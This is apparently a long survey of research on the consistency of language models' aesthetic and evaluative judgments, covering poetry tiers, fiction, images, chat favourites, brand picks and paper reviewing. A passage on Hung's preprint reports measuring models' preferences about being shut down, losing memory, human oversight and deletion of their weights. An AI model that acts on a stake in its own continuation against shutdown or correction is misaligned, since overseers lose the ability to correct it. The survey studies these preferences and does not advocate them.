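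In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) gave the same poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two leading models of 2024. They drew 100 random batches of 15 poems, with five from each tier, and asked each model to score every poem's quality from 1 to 5 and list the batch from best to worst. The first poem on a list earned 15 points, the second 14, and so on. Each poem appeared in about 17 batches, and all 90 were then ranked by their average points.

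| How the model received the poems | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, to sort into three tiers | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| All 90 together, averaged over ten random orders | 0.57 | usually failed |
| In batches of 15, averaged over 100 batches | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The figures are correlations with the tiers. Small batches may have helped partly because ranking poems forces a model to criticize some of them. When GPT-4o judged the poems one at a time, it put only 11 in the bottom tier (all correctly), and a 2023 version of GPT-4 put none there. People who show an assistant a single poem are using this more lenient method.

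A correlation of 0.87 is easier to judge in terms of misplaced poems. Cut the final ranking into thirds, and let $d$ be the number of tiers by which each poem is out of place. With 30 poems per tier, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{120}$$

so 0.87 means that $\sum d^2$ is 16, and that at least 74 of the 90 poems landed in the right third. But a judge that could pick out the forum poems perfectly, and ordered the other 60 at random, would misplace about 30 poems by one tier and still reach 0.75. Claude did somewhat better than that. Its average points were 11.7 for the top tier, 9.1 for the middle and 3.3 for the bottom, so it separated edited from unedited poems much more clearly than it separated *Poetry* from the smaller magazines.

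The correlation of 0.87 shows good judgment only to the extent that the tiers reflect quality. Sawicki and colleagues compare the tiers to the ranking of scientific journals, where a prestigious venue is a rough guide to quality. Editors reject a great deal of bad verse, but they also share tastes, and the amateur readers' negative correlation suggests that those tastes differ from many other people's. The result is good evidence that Claude 3 Opus could predict which poems editors would print, and weaker evidence that it could tell which poems were better. The negative correlation also makes the comparison with non-experts less impressive, since random guesses would have matched the tiers better than the non-experts' ratings of quality did.

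The models may also have recognized some of the poems or poets. All 90 poems dated from 2015 or earlier, and the prompt required the model to return each poem's author and title, so the names were apparently visible. The Consensual Assessment Technique, the expert-rating method that inspired the study, requires that judges not know who made a work. None of the study's four experiments removed the names or checked whether the models recognized the poems, so some of the 0.87 could be attribution bias that happened to favor the right poems.

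To test consistency, Sawicki and colleagues had each model judge one batch of 15 poems ten times at temperature 1. They report intraclass correlations between 0.90 and 0.99, but these describe the average of all ten runs. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula around gives the reliability of a single run, $r_1$, from the reliability of an average of $k$ runs, $r_k$:

$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k - (k-1)\,r_k}$$

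With $k = 10$, the reported range corresponds to single-run reliabilities of about 0.47 to 0.91. The batch contained poems from all three tiers, so reliability would probably be lower for 15 poems from the same issue of *Poetry*.

### Models that agree with each other and not with experts

*Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (Ma, Yao and Haensch, 2025) compared models' verdicts with those of scholars. Six small open models wrote about 15,000 poems in a Tang dynasty form with strict rules of tone and rhyme. Each model then scored every poem from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Two scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored 150 of the poems, 50 from each of the three models whose poems the other models had rated highest.

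The scholars gave Google's Gemma an average of 1.72 for following the rules of sound, compared with 4.46 for Alibaba's Qwen. Gemma often broke the tonal pattern and sometimes put English words in the middle of a Chinese verse. The model judges gave the two almost the same marks. The six judges also scored more alike on the rules of sound than on any other quality.

Across all 150 poems, correlations between the scholars' scores and the models' average scores ranged from 0.10 for imagery to 0.31 for theme. These values are low partly because only one scholar scored each poem, which adds noise to the human scores, and because all the poems came from the three top-rated writers, which narrows the range of quality. But neither problem could produce a gap of 2.7 points between two averages of 50 poems, and a broken tonal pattern is not a matter of taste. Ma and colleagues attribute the shared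 error to gaps in the models' training data. If they are right, a panel of similar models would give the same wrong verdict, and the verdict would look more certain.

Sawicki and colleagues' much higher correlations came from larger models, English poems and tiers that were far apart, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

### Ten science fiction stories, seven times over

Fewer studies repeat verdicts on fiction. In *Subjective Evaluation Profile Analysis of Science Fiction Short Stories* (Otsuka, 2025), six models each evaluated ten short stories in seven separate sessions on one day. Otsuka wrote the stories in Japanese with help from ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude translated them into English, so neither model served as a judge. Because the stories were new, no judge could repeat a published opinion of them. Otsuka asked the models for a score from 0 to 100 based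 on structure, originality, emotional effect and literary quality.

Otsuka measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is a different coefficient from Krippendorff's. Applied to repeated sessions, it gives the reliability of a model's total score over all seven, so the formula above converts it into the reliability of one session:

| Model | Alpha over seven sessions | Implied reliability of one session |
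|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 3 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.35 | 0.07 |

Otsuka's rank correlations between sessions, 0.83 for Grok and 0.10 for Gemini, fit the last column well. A correlation of 0.10 means that two Gemini rankings of these stories would be nearly unrelated. NotebookLM, Google's tool for working with uploaded documents, gave identical scores in all seven sessions. Otsuka thinks this suggests a deterministic process, but warns that some services may have reused stored answers because the sessions were run close together.

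The design probably made the models look less consistent than they would in conversation. The prompt banned ties and required at least ten points between the best and worst stories, so a model had to rank the stories even if it would otherwise have scored them about equally. All ten stories came from the same writer, working with the same two models, so they may have been close in quality.

Scores varied much more for some stories than for others. Their standard deviation across all models and sessions ranged from 5.0 points to 10.6, depending on the story. These figures combine disagreement between models with changes in each model's scores from session to session, and they include differences in how harshly the models score in general.

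Otsuka suggests that the models may resemble schools of criticism, each with its own values. If so, a model's verdicts should resemble its own earlier verdicts more than they resemble another model's. Grok's did, since all seven of its sessions fell into one statistical cluster. The sessions of Sonnet 4 and o3 were spread over several clusters, and Gemini's rankings were too unstable to reflect any school. The models did have distinctive vocabularies. Characteristic words in o3's comments included "exposition" and "prose", while NotebookLM's were more about consciousness and psychology. So a model can write about fiction in a recognizable way without having a stable opinion of which story is best.

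### Agreement above 94%

Much higher figures come from *SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), a system for evaluating literature in several rounds. It covers 100 short stories, 50 by canonical authors such as Chekhov and Woolf, 30 from pulp magazines and 20 by language models. GPT-5-mini scores each story from 1 to 5 on twelve qualities, grouped under culture, emotion and philosophy. It gives initial scores in the first round, then checks its work for inappropriate assumptions, confusion between the three groups and insufficient evidence, and gives final scores in the fifth round. A separate "validator", also GPT-5-mini, scores each story once.

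Wang and Zhou report that 98.8% of scores converged and that the evaluator and validator agreed more than 94% of the time. Both figures depend heavily on the procedure.

A score counts as converged if it changes by less than 0.3 between the fourth and fifth rounds. By then, the model can see its own earlier scores and reasons. In the fourth round it is told to adjust its confidence ratings but not its scores, and in the fifth it is told to consolidate. A model that follows these instructions will converge even if its first-round scores were close to arbitrary. The rounds together form a single run, and a fresh run could produce different scores that converge just as well.

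The 94% would be more informative if the validator worked independently, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it does. According to the main text, the validator has no access to the evaluator's output, but according to the appendix, it receives all five rounds. The validator also has to check the evaluator's reasoning for errors, which requires reading that reasoning. If it reads the evaluator's scores before choosing its own, they could easily influence it.

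The standard is lenient even for two independent judges, because scores count as agreeing when they differ by less than 0.5. The pulp stories' average emotion scores have a standard deviation of only 0.24. Two judges who drew scores at random from a normal distribution with that spread would agree about 86% of the time. For the canonical stories, with a standard deviation of 0.31, the figure is about 75%. Scores for single qualities probably vary more than these averages, which would lower chance agreement, but 94% is still far less impressive than it looks. Canonical stories average 4.02 and pulp stories 3.85, a gap only about a third of the 0.5 threshold.

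*SAGE* is better at detecting large differences. The machine-written stories averaged 2.83, far below both groups of human-written stories. Those machine-written stories came from older open models, and Wang and Zhou deliberately included some that people had rated poorly.

Wang and Zhou also ran the system in two modes. The first supplied the text without a title or author, and the second supplied only the title and author and asked for a summary of critical opinion. Average scores for culture, emotion and philosophy differed by no more than 0.05 between the modes. Wang and Zhou suggest a hopeful interpretation, that reading and reputation lead to the same verdict, but also consider that the model may recognize famous stories from their style. Similar averages are weak evidence for either explanation, because large differences on individual stories can cancel out. The 20 machine-written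 stories also have no critical opinion to summarize, so the model's scores for them in the second mode must have some other basis.

No professional critic scored the stories. Testing the system's reliability would require rerunning all five rounds, preferably with a second model as the validator.

### Pictures

Yao and Qiu, in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, gave five small open models the Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, a psychological test from 1979 with 50 pairs of abstract designs. The designs in each pair are alike except that one has deliberate flaws, and the task is to pick the one without them. In the original study, adults chose correctly about 70% of the time and children about 60%. The models scored 49.5%, no better than chance.

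Each model saw every pair five times, with a different prompt each time. Averaged over the models, the prompts made almost no difference, with accuracy between 47.6% and 50.8%. For individual models they made a large one:

| Model | Best prompt | Worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Idefics2-8B | 63.4% (compare "visual harmony") | 35.7% (describe, then choose) |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Nano VL | 65.9% (choose without describing) | 38.8% (compare "aesthetic appeal") |

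The effect of a prompt's wording depends on which model receives it. For its accuracy to move that far, Idefics2 must have changed its choice on at least about a quarter of the pairs. Each percentage is based on at most 50 answers and could easily be off by 10 points or more, but across all 25 combinations, the interaction between wording and model is too strong to be chance.

The difference in accuracy between wordings may have little to do with taste. Yao and Qiu don't report testing whether the verdicts change when the two designs swap places, and position bias alone could produce such a difference. If the better design is on the left in 60% of the pairs, a wording that makes a model always answer "left" will give 60% accuracy, and one that makes it always answer "right" will give 40%. The models they tested are also far smaller than those behind popular assistants.

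With stronger models, the choice of judge can matter more than the choice of prompt. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues, 2026), nine models wrote critiques of 1,227 photographs from an online forum where photographers ask for feedback. Four judge models then compared critiques by six of these models with human ones, for 100 photographs each, and chose the critique that would be more useful to the photographer. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the machine's critique, for four of the six writers:

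| Writer of the critique | GPT-4o | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73 | 39 | 11 | 11 |
| InternVL3-8B | 81 | 38 | 12 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 95 | 78 | 73 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 85 |

All the judges rated the large models' critiques above the small models', but they disagreed sharply about whether a small model's critique was better than a person's. Version drift was large between two models from the same company, as GPT-4o clearly preferred the small models' critiques and the later GPT-5.5 clearly preferred people's. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not rerun the comparisons, but noise between runs is very unlikely to explain differences of 60 or 70 points over 100 pairs.

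The researchers suspect that GPT-4o favors its own style, which many open models learn from its outputs. Length also affected its preference. When the writers were limited to 30–60 words, closer to the human average of 54, GPT-4o's preference for the two small models fell to 57%.

These verdicts concern the critiques, and don't show whether the judges would disagree as much about the photographs themselves.

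### Agreeing on what is vivid or funny, but not on what is better

The four photography judges did agree on how similar two critiques were in substance. On a scale from 1 to 5, any two judges' ratings were within one point of each other for 98% of the pairs. Most ratings were close to 2, which makes agreement easier, but the judges' ratings also had an average rank correlation of 0.86. So they apparently read the critiques in much the same way but valued them differently.

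*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on a much larger scale. In that study, 21 judge models compared 50,013 pairs of responses, first choosing the better one and then saying which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and humor. Two judges agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9% when they chose different winners.

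In one example, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which of two answers about exercising at home was better. All 19 found the second answer more specific, and all 18 whose judgment of insight didn't depend on the order of the answers found the first more insightful. In another example, 19 of 21 judges found the same answer funnier. Seven people who judged 21 disputed pairs also agreed more often on attributes (92.8%) than on winners (57.6%).

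To explain how this can happen, Cao and colleagues model each judge's choice as a weighted sum of attributes:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_m w_m d_m\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $d_m$ is 1 if work A has more of attribute $m$ and −1 if work B does, $w_m$ is the weight of that attribute for the judge, and $b$ is any general leaning. Suppose two judges agree that novel A is more vivid and novel B is funnier. One gives vividness a weight of 1 and humor a weight of 0.4, and the other reverses these weights. If neither has a general leaning, the first chooses A with probability $\sigma(0.6)$, or 65%, and the second with probability $\sigma(-0.6)$, or 35%.

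The fitted weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61, but each judge's weights from one half of the data closely matched its weights from the other half, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. A judge model may therefore have steady priorities even though its verdicts on close pairs vary. The weights describe the model's choices and may not correspond to anything it computes.

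Several features of the study make agreement on attributes look higher than it would be in ordinary use. The 85.9% includes only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which removes the most uncertain cases. It also leaves out two judges with severe position bias, and including them lowers the figure to 83.6%. The figure also averages very different attributes. Among judges who chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% on which response was more harmful, but only 68.4% on which had the better strategy and 64.2% on which was more accurate. The last two are close to verdicts themselves, and "well written" would probably behave more like them than like "specific" or "funny".

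Different weights don't explain every disagreement either. Cao and colleagues also examined cases in which two judges had at least 20 attribute judgments in common and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases.

The pairs came from general collections of answers and summaries, so the study doesn't show whether the same holds for literature. The Tang poems show that a shared description can be wrong, and the Queneau study found that changing the stated author could lead a model to describe the same passage as absurd instead of imaginative. Still, asking an assistant which of two novels is funnier will probably give a more repeatable answer than asking which is better.

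### Whole novels and paintings

None of these studies tested whether a model gives the same verdict on a whole novel or a painting when the question is repeated, or when the order of two such works is swapped. The stories in *SAGE* are at most 8,000 words long, and the pictures in Yao and Qiu's test are simple abstract designs.

Longer works may be harder to judge. Claude 3 Opus matched the poetry tiers much better with 15 poems per prompt than with 90, although each poem's score also came from more runs in the smaller batches. GPT-4o completed a ranking of all 90 in only 3 of 20 attempts. Current models handle long texts better, but in a comparison of two novels, hundreds of pages still separate the opening of one from the end of the other. A test would need to present the novels in both orders and run each order several times. It would also need to include unpublished books alongside famous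 ones, to distinguish verdicts based on the supplied text from those based on training data.

A model's verdict on a picture may depend on the words around it. Ghiasvand and colleagues had models critique photographs without seeing them, using only the title and the photographer's comments. These critiques scored on average only about 0.03 lower than those written with the photograph, on an automatic measure of topical similarity to the human critiques that has a maximum of 1. Kimi K2.6 declined to write a critique without the photograph for 11% of the posts, while every other model declined for about 1% or fewer.

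## What chat assistants answer when asked for their favourites

In the studies of poems, stories and pictures, a researcher supplied the works and the model only judged them. An assistant asked for its favourite animal or novel also has to come up with the candidates, and it usually has no criteria for choosing among them. Much of the evidence on this is informal and comes from a few dozen chats. The larger studies mostly use items that are easier to count than novels, such as brands and baby names.

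### The octopus, first and second

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 for their favourite animal, ten times each and always in a new chat. The assistants chose the octopus in 37 of the 40 chats, and Gemini chose the dolphin in the other three. Ten identical answers don't prove that a model always gives that answer, since a model that answers "octopus" 75% of the time would still do so in all ten chats in about one of every 18 sets of ten.

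Schwitzgebel compares this with a larger survey by Sean Harrington, who asked 22 models the question 113 times each. The octopus again came first, but with only 37% of the 2,486 answers, ahead of the dolphin with 24% and the dog with 12%. The octopus's lower share doesn't mean each model was less consistent, since Grok 3 reduced it by almost always answering "tiger". Differences in the prompt or updates to the models may also have contributed.

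Schwitzgebel then started three new chats with each assistant and began by asking for its second-favourite animal. In 11 of the 12 chats the answer was the octopus again, although it should have been a different animal if the octopus was the favourite. When he then asked for the favourite, the assistants chose crows, ravens or corvids in general in eight of the 12 chats.

One likely explanation is that "octopus" is the most probable answer to any question about favourite animals, even one that asks for the second favourite. A model that has already given that answer would then name another animal as its favourite, since repeating "octopus" would be a contradiction, though Gemini did contradict itself this way once. The ranking would therefore depend on the order of the questions.

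In ten of the chats, the assistant had put the octopus second and another animal first. Schwitzgebel asked in each of these whether it would have chosen the octopus if he had asked for its favourite at the start. Every answer was "no" or "probably not". He also asked how often it would name the octopus as its favourite:

| Assistant | Named the octopus when asked for its favourite first | Estimate given in the later chats |
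|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 10 of 10 | 0% or close to it |
| Grok 4 | 10 of 10 | 0% or close to it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 of 10 | 2% to 25% |
| Gemini 3 | 7 of 10 | 0% and 30% |

When first asked for their favourite ice cream flavour, ChatGPT and Grok tended to name mint chocolate chip. They also tended to name it when first asked for their second favourite, and then wrongly denied that they would have named it as their favourite.

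These are small samples, but the estimates are too far off for chance to explain. They don't show how well an assistant would predict its answers in a fresh chat. Each of these assistants had just called another animal its favourite, and the reply most consistent with that conversation was a false statement about other conversations. Whether each conversation has its own speaker, with its own favourite, is a separate question. Repeating the original question in new chats is therefore a better way to find out how firm an assistant's favourite is than asking the assistant how firm it is.

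Chat assistants can answer consistently even when they say they have no favourites. Schwitzgebel had deleted the chats, but recalled that Claude and Gemini typically began by saying that they didn't really have favourites. They still named the octopus nearly every time.

### Favourite books

The evidence about books is thinner. In one informal trial, Claude's five favourite books were rather different when the question was in French instead of English. A single trial can't separate the effect of language from run-to-run variation.

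Studies of other questions suggest that the language of a question affects some models' answers much more than others'. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss yes-or-no votes to eight models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8% and Mistral on 50.0%. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) had eight models answer 18 dilemmas about values 40 times each, then repeated the test in English translation. The preferred answer changed on two to six of the 18 dilemmas, depending on the model.

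Unlike a ballot question, a question about favourite books may not mean the same thing in every language. The language suggests what the user has read, and a person talking to a French reader might also mention more French books. So a model that gives a different list in French could be responding sensibly to its audience, though the list would then be a poor guide to a fixed taste.

Watkins's *Aesthetically Phenotyping the Claudes* studies models' tastes without asking them what they like. Six Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6, each free-associated in 100 conversations, starting from prompts as minimal as a single full stop. All six models then read a sample of 30 conversations from each model and suggested 20 books, 20 albums and 20 films that the text called to mind. Opus 4.6 chose 20 of each from the pooled suggestions for each model, and no two models ended up with the same selection.

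It is hard to tell how much of the difference between shelves reflects the models. Opus 4.6 had instructions to aim for range and diversity as well as consensus, and two shelves for the same model might also have differed. Each sample left 70 conversations unused, so a second shelf for each model could easily be made from 30 of those. This would show whether two shelves for the same model have more in common than shelves for different models.

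### Naming, choosing and recommending

The wording of a request can change which favourite a model gives, even when the model answers each wording fairly consistently. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand, from running shoes to banks. Four versions of the request asked the models to name a brand, choose one, recommend one, or give recommendations and then say which one they would pick.

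| Request | Answers matching the brand the model usually names | Categories where the most common answer across models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 of 42 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 of 42 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 of 42 |
| Recommend, then pick one | 31% | 26 of 42 |

Little of the drop from 89% to 31% reflects inconsistency. "Name a running shoe brand" is only a request for an example, and a person might name Nike but recommend Brooks, as the models did. Answers to the later requests were also fairly concentrated, with the most common brand receiving between 60% and 69% of them, depending on the request, when averaged over the 42 categories. But "choose" is close to "what's your favourite?", and even the small change from "name" to "choose" changed many answers.

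Parikh also examined when in training these preferences arise, using three families of open models whose developers published a version after each stage. The main shift came with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. This stage raised the probability of picking the recommended brand over the better-known one by 24, 11 and 16 percentage points. The training pairs contained almost no brand recommendations. A search of 260,000 pairs for one of the families found three in which the better answer named the brand that models now pick. The same stage also changed preferences unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, one model picked pesto 27% of the time before this stage and 67% after.

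Parikh suspects that the preferences come from the judge models that decide which training answers are better. In the one model family with a single judge, GPT-4o, training moved the model's picks 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This result is tentative, because Parikh tested a later release of GPT-4o than the one that judged the data, and the 90% interval runs from 2 to 14 points. If Parikh is right, a judge's preferences can spread to models trained on its verdicts. That might help explain why assistants from four companies share a favourite animal, although none of Parikh's requests used the word "favourite".

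In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested questions with even less basis for an answer. They asked five models to choose between two baby names, two numbers or two invented city names. They presented each pair in both orders and with 50 paraphrases of a question such as "Which of these two names do you prefer?" Every model chose the larger number in between 70% and 79% of comparisons. The models also preferred baby names popular in 2020 to names from 1960.

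These leanings reveal little about how stable any one choice is. A model that picks the larger number in 75% of comparisons might do so three times out of four for every pair, or it might always pick the larger number for three-quarters of the pairs and always the smaller one for the rest. Blumer and colleagues found that seemingly trivial changes of wording altered the choices and strengthened or weakened particular leanings, often for no obvious reason. An exception is "Which item would you select first?", which might favour names that come earlier in the alphabet. A model can therefore favour a certain kind of name overall without reliably preferring one particular name to another.

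### Two studies that seem to disagree

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found very consistent preferences in five leading models. Each model compared 72 possible recipients of donations, all of one type that the paper doesn't name. It judged all 2,556 pairs five times, with the order alternating, and also ranked 36 of the recipients directly five times. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 for every model.

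As a check, the models also put the recipients in alphabetical order. They did this almost perfectly, and the result barely correlated with their preferences, so the agreement wasn't a side effect of how models sort lists. The preferences also carried over to advice. When a user with $1,000 to give away asked which of two recipients to choose, the rankings based on the models' answers correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 with the earlier pairwise rankings.

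Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, a preprint from a short research sprint, reports much less consistency. Eight models faced 15 outcomes that might matter to an AI system, such as being shut down, losing its memory between conversations or doing repetitive work. Hung measured their preferences in five formats, with five repeats of each:

- a choice between two outcomes;
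- a prediction of which outcome the model would choose;
- a points game in which one option also brings the outcome, at rising levels described in numbers, to find the level at which the model gives up the points;
- the same game with the levels described in words;
- a direct question about how much of one outcome the model would trade for another.

The main analysis covers five of the models, because the other three gave too many answers that Hung couldn't score. Claude Opus 4.8 was one of those left out. Hung splits the variance in scores into components and calculates a generalizability coefficient, which works much like an ICC:

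$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_{mo}}{\sigma^2_{mo} + \sigma^2_{mfo}/n_f + \sigma^2_e/(n_f n_r)}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{mo}$ is the variance from differences between models in how they rank the outcomes, as far as these hold across formats. $\sigma^2_{mfo}$ is the variance from differences that appear only in particular formats, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the noise between repeats. With $n_f = 5$ formats and $n_r = 5$ repeats, the result is

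$$G = \frac{0.0279}{0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25} \approx 0.35$$

With one format and one repeat it is only 0.05. Reaching the usual standard of 0.8 would take about 38 formats.

This coefficient answers a narrower question than whether a model's ranking is stable. If all five models put the same outcome last in every format, that would be a very stable preference, but it wouldn't count, because it doesn't distinguish one model from another. Someone who consults a single assistant would want to include shared preferences. Hung's components make this possible. Shared preferences add 0.1883 to the signal, and shifts between formats that the models have in common add 0.3124 to the noise. For one format asked once, the reliability of a single model's ranking is then

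$$\frac{0.0279 + 0.1883}{0.0279 + 0.1883 + 0.1963 + 0.3124 + 0.3279} \approx 0.21$$

Averaging many repeats removes the last term but raises the result only to 0.30, still far below the 0.91 in Slama and colleagues' study. Rankings from two different formats should also have an average correlation of 0.30.

### Why the results can both be right

An important difference between the two studies is that Slama and colleagues changed the layout of the task but kept the question almost the same. In one version, models chose which of two recipients had "the most positive impact on the world", and in the other they ranked recipients by how good they were for the world. Hung also found high agreement between similar formats. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.99 between choices and predictions of choices, and 0.86 between the two points games. But the correlation between choices and the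 points games was only 0.01 for the version in numbers and −0.29 for the version in words. Hung acknowledges that a wording error could explain the negative figure, but the 0.01 also shows almost no agreement.

Some of the formats may also fail to measure a preference. When asked how much of one outcome they would trade for another, Claude answered zero on every scored item and Gemini on 96%. These zeros could be a way of declining the question. If so, they make answers depend more on the format without showing that the models have contradictory preferences.

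Hung's models predicted their choices with a correlation of 0.99, whereas the assistants failed to predict that they would choose the octopus. But Hung's models made each prediction in a fresh conversation, before committing to any answer, and a model told to predict its choice may simply make the choice. The result fits the idea that the assistants mispredicted because they had already named another favourite.

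Consistency also depends on the items being compared. Models have probably read a great deal about organizations that take donations, and the 72 may have differed widely in merit, which makes any ranking easier to repeat. There is much less writing about how a language model should weigh losing its memory against doing repetitive work. In Hung's results, differences between models over human oversight were largely consistent across formats, with a coefficient of 0.89, but the coefficient for the deletion of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) was zero. Hung notes that the zero shows only that these formats couldn't distinguish between the models, not that the models are indifferent to deletion.

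Neither study tested its items in the other's formats, so the relative importance of format and item is unknown. A favourite novel resembles both sets of items in some ways. As with the donation recipients, models can draw on plenty of published opinion. But "favourite", "best" and "the one you'd reread" are different questions, and agreement between two layouts of one question is weak evidence that a model would give the same answer to all three.

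### Allowing "it depends"

Schwitzgebel sometimes had to add "if you had to choose" before an assistant would name a favourite animal. Forcing a choice can make indifference look like a preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens by letting 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing 16 values, such as truthfulness and creativity. The models gave one of these neutral answers in at least 48.2% of the comparisons, and some did so almost every time.

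Allowing neutral answers also changed how well models' stated values matched their choices in concrete dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the stated values could be neutral. When answers to the dilemmas could be neutral as well, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below. Mahajan and colleagues dropped neutral answers from the rankings, so the rise partly reflects the removal of weak preferences, and the fall partly reflects having too few decisive answers left. The same model can therefore seem to have firm values or hardly any, depending on which answers the researcher allows. For favourites, it would help to report both how often an assistant declines to choose and what it chooses when pressed.

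A model's role can have a similar effect. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models questions on which people disagree, including 100 about matters of taste in areas such as the arts, food and travel. One was whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The models often chose the neutral option when answering such questions directly. They took sides much more often when comparing two short written answers, one for each side, even though they could declare a tie.

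This result could reflect either a hidden opinion or the quality of the arguments. Radharapu and colleagues noticed that the judges gave more weight to the quality of the reasoning than to the position it supported. A model could, without contradiction, rate live and recorded music as equally enjoyable and the case for live music as better written. The study also tested models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it measured how often they were neutral, not whether they took the same side each time.

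## Audits of models reviewing scientific papers

Scientific papers are long arguments, and unlike novels and paintings, they have an agreed record of expert verdicts. Some conferences publish every submission with its reviewers' scores and the final decision. Paper reviewing is therefore the best-measured case of a model judging a substantial piece of intellectual work.

Conferences already use models in peer review. In 2026, the AI conference AAAI added an AI-generated review to the two human reviews in its first round, and its instructions specify that the AI review contains no ratings or recommendations. The AAAI call for 2027 keeps the arrangement and describes the AI review as "non-decisional". ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, allows reviewers limited help from a model if they disclose it (*Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*). Unofficial use is also common.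 *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) cites a survey at the ICML 2026 conference in which 22.5% of reviewers working under a ban on language models said that they had used one.

AAAI's AI reviews list strengths and faults but leave out the verdict. The studies below asked for the verdict too.

### Three reviews of the same paper

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main conferences on language technology. Each model was given five prompts and gave an overall score from 1 to 5. Four open-weight models reviewed every paper three times per prompt at temperature 1. Their three scores were not all the same in 40.5% of cases, and the gap was more than half a point in 22.1%. By the arithmetic used earlier, two runs picked at random would disagree in at least 27% of cases.

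| Model | Cases with differing scores (steadiest to least steady prompt) | Average error against the human mean | Correlation with the closest human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9% to 27% | 1.10 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17% to 36% | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17% to 74% | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 52% to 85% | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Llama was the most consistent of the four models and also the least accurate. Averaged over the five prompts, none of the models did better than giving every paper a score of 2.5, which is perfectly consistent and has an average error of 0.68.

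Requiring whole-number scores can hide small changes, but it also turns some of them into changes of a full point. With the shortest prompt, which allowed fractions, Qwen's scores differed in 85% of cases, but by more than half a point in only 34%. With a prompt that demanded whole numbers, they differed in 61% of cases, always by at least a full point.

Each model's average error varied by only about 0.02 points between runs, but by up to about 0.25 points between prompts. As with the chatbots' win rates, chance differences in single verdicts largely cancel out over 984 papers, whereas changing the prompt shifts many scores in the same direction. Both kinds of variation affect the score of a single paper.

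*Review Arcade* reports no reruns of its two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) measured how much some comparable models' scores varied between runs by having each model review each of ten papers ten times on a scale from 1 to 10. The standard deviation between runs was 0.48 for GPT-5.5, 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.85 for GLM4.7 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. For Gemini, the difference between two scores for the same paper would have a standard deviation of about 1.24 × √2, or 1.75 points.

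*APRES* (2026) ran four older models from OpenAI and Google twice each and found their accept-or-reject decisions more consistent than human peer review. Models from different companies agreed less, in some cases less than a random baseline.

### Instructions that shift every score

The effect of a prompt on accuracy is easiest to see in a much larger sample. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, had DeepSeek-V3.2 rate 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024 from 1 to 10 under ten prompts, and compared each rating with the average of the paper's human ratings. Four of the prompts show the pattern:

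| Prompt | Average gap (model minus human) | Standard deviation of the gaps | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review form only | +1.46 | 1.16 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| Standard review | +1.33 | 1.13 | 1.46 | 0.42 |
| Form plus guidance up to Area Chair level | +0.20 | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| The same plus past scores and an instruction to mark down | +0.05 | 1.18 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

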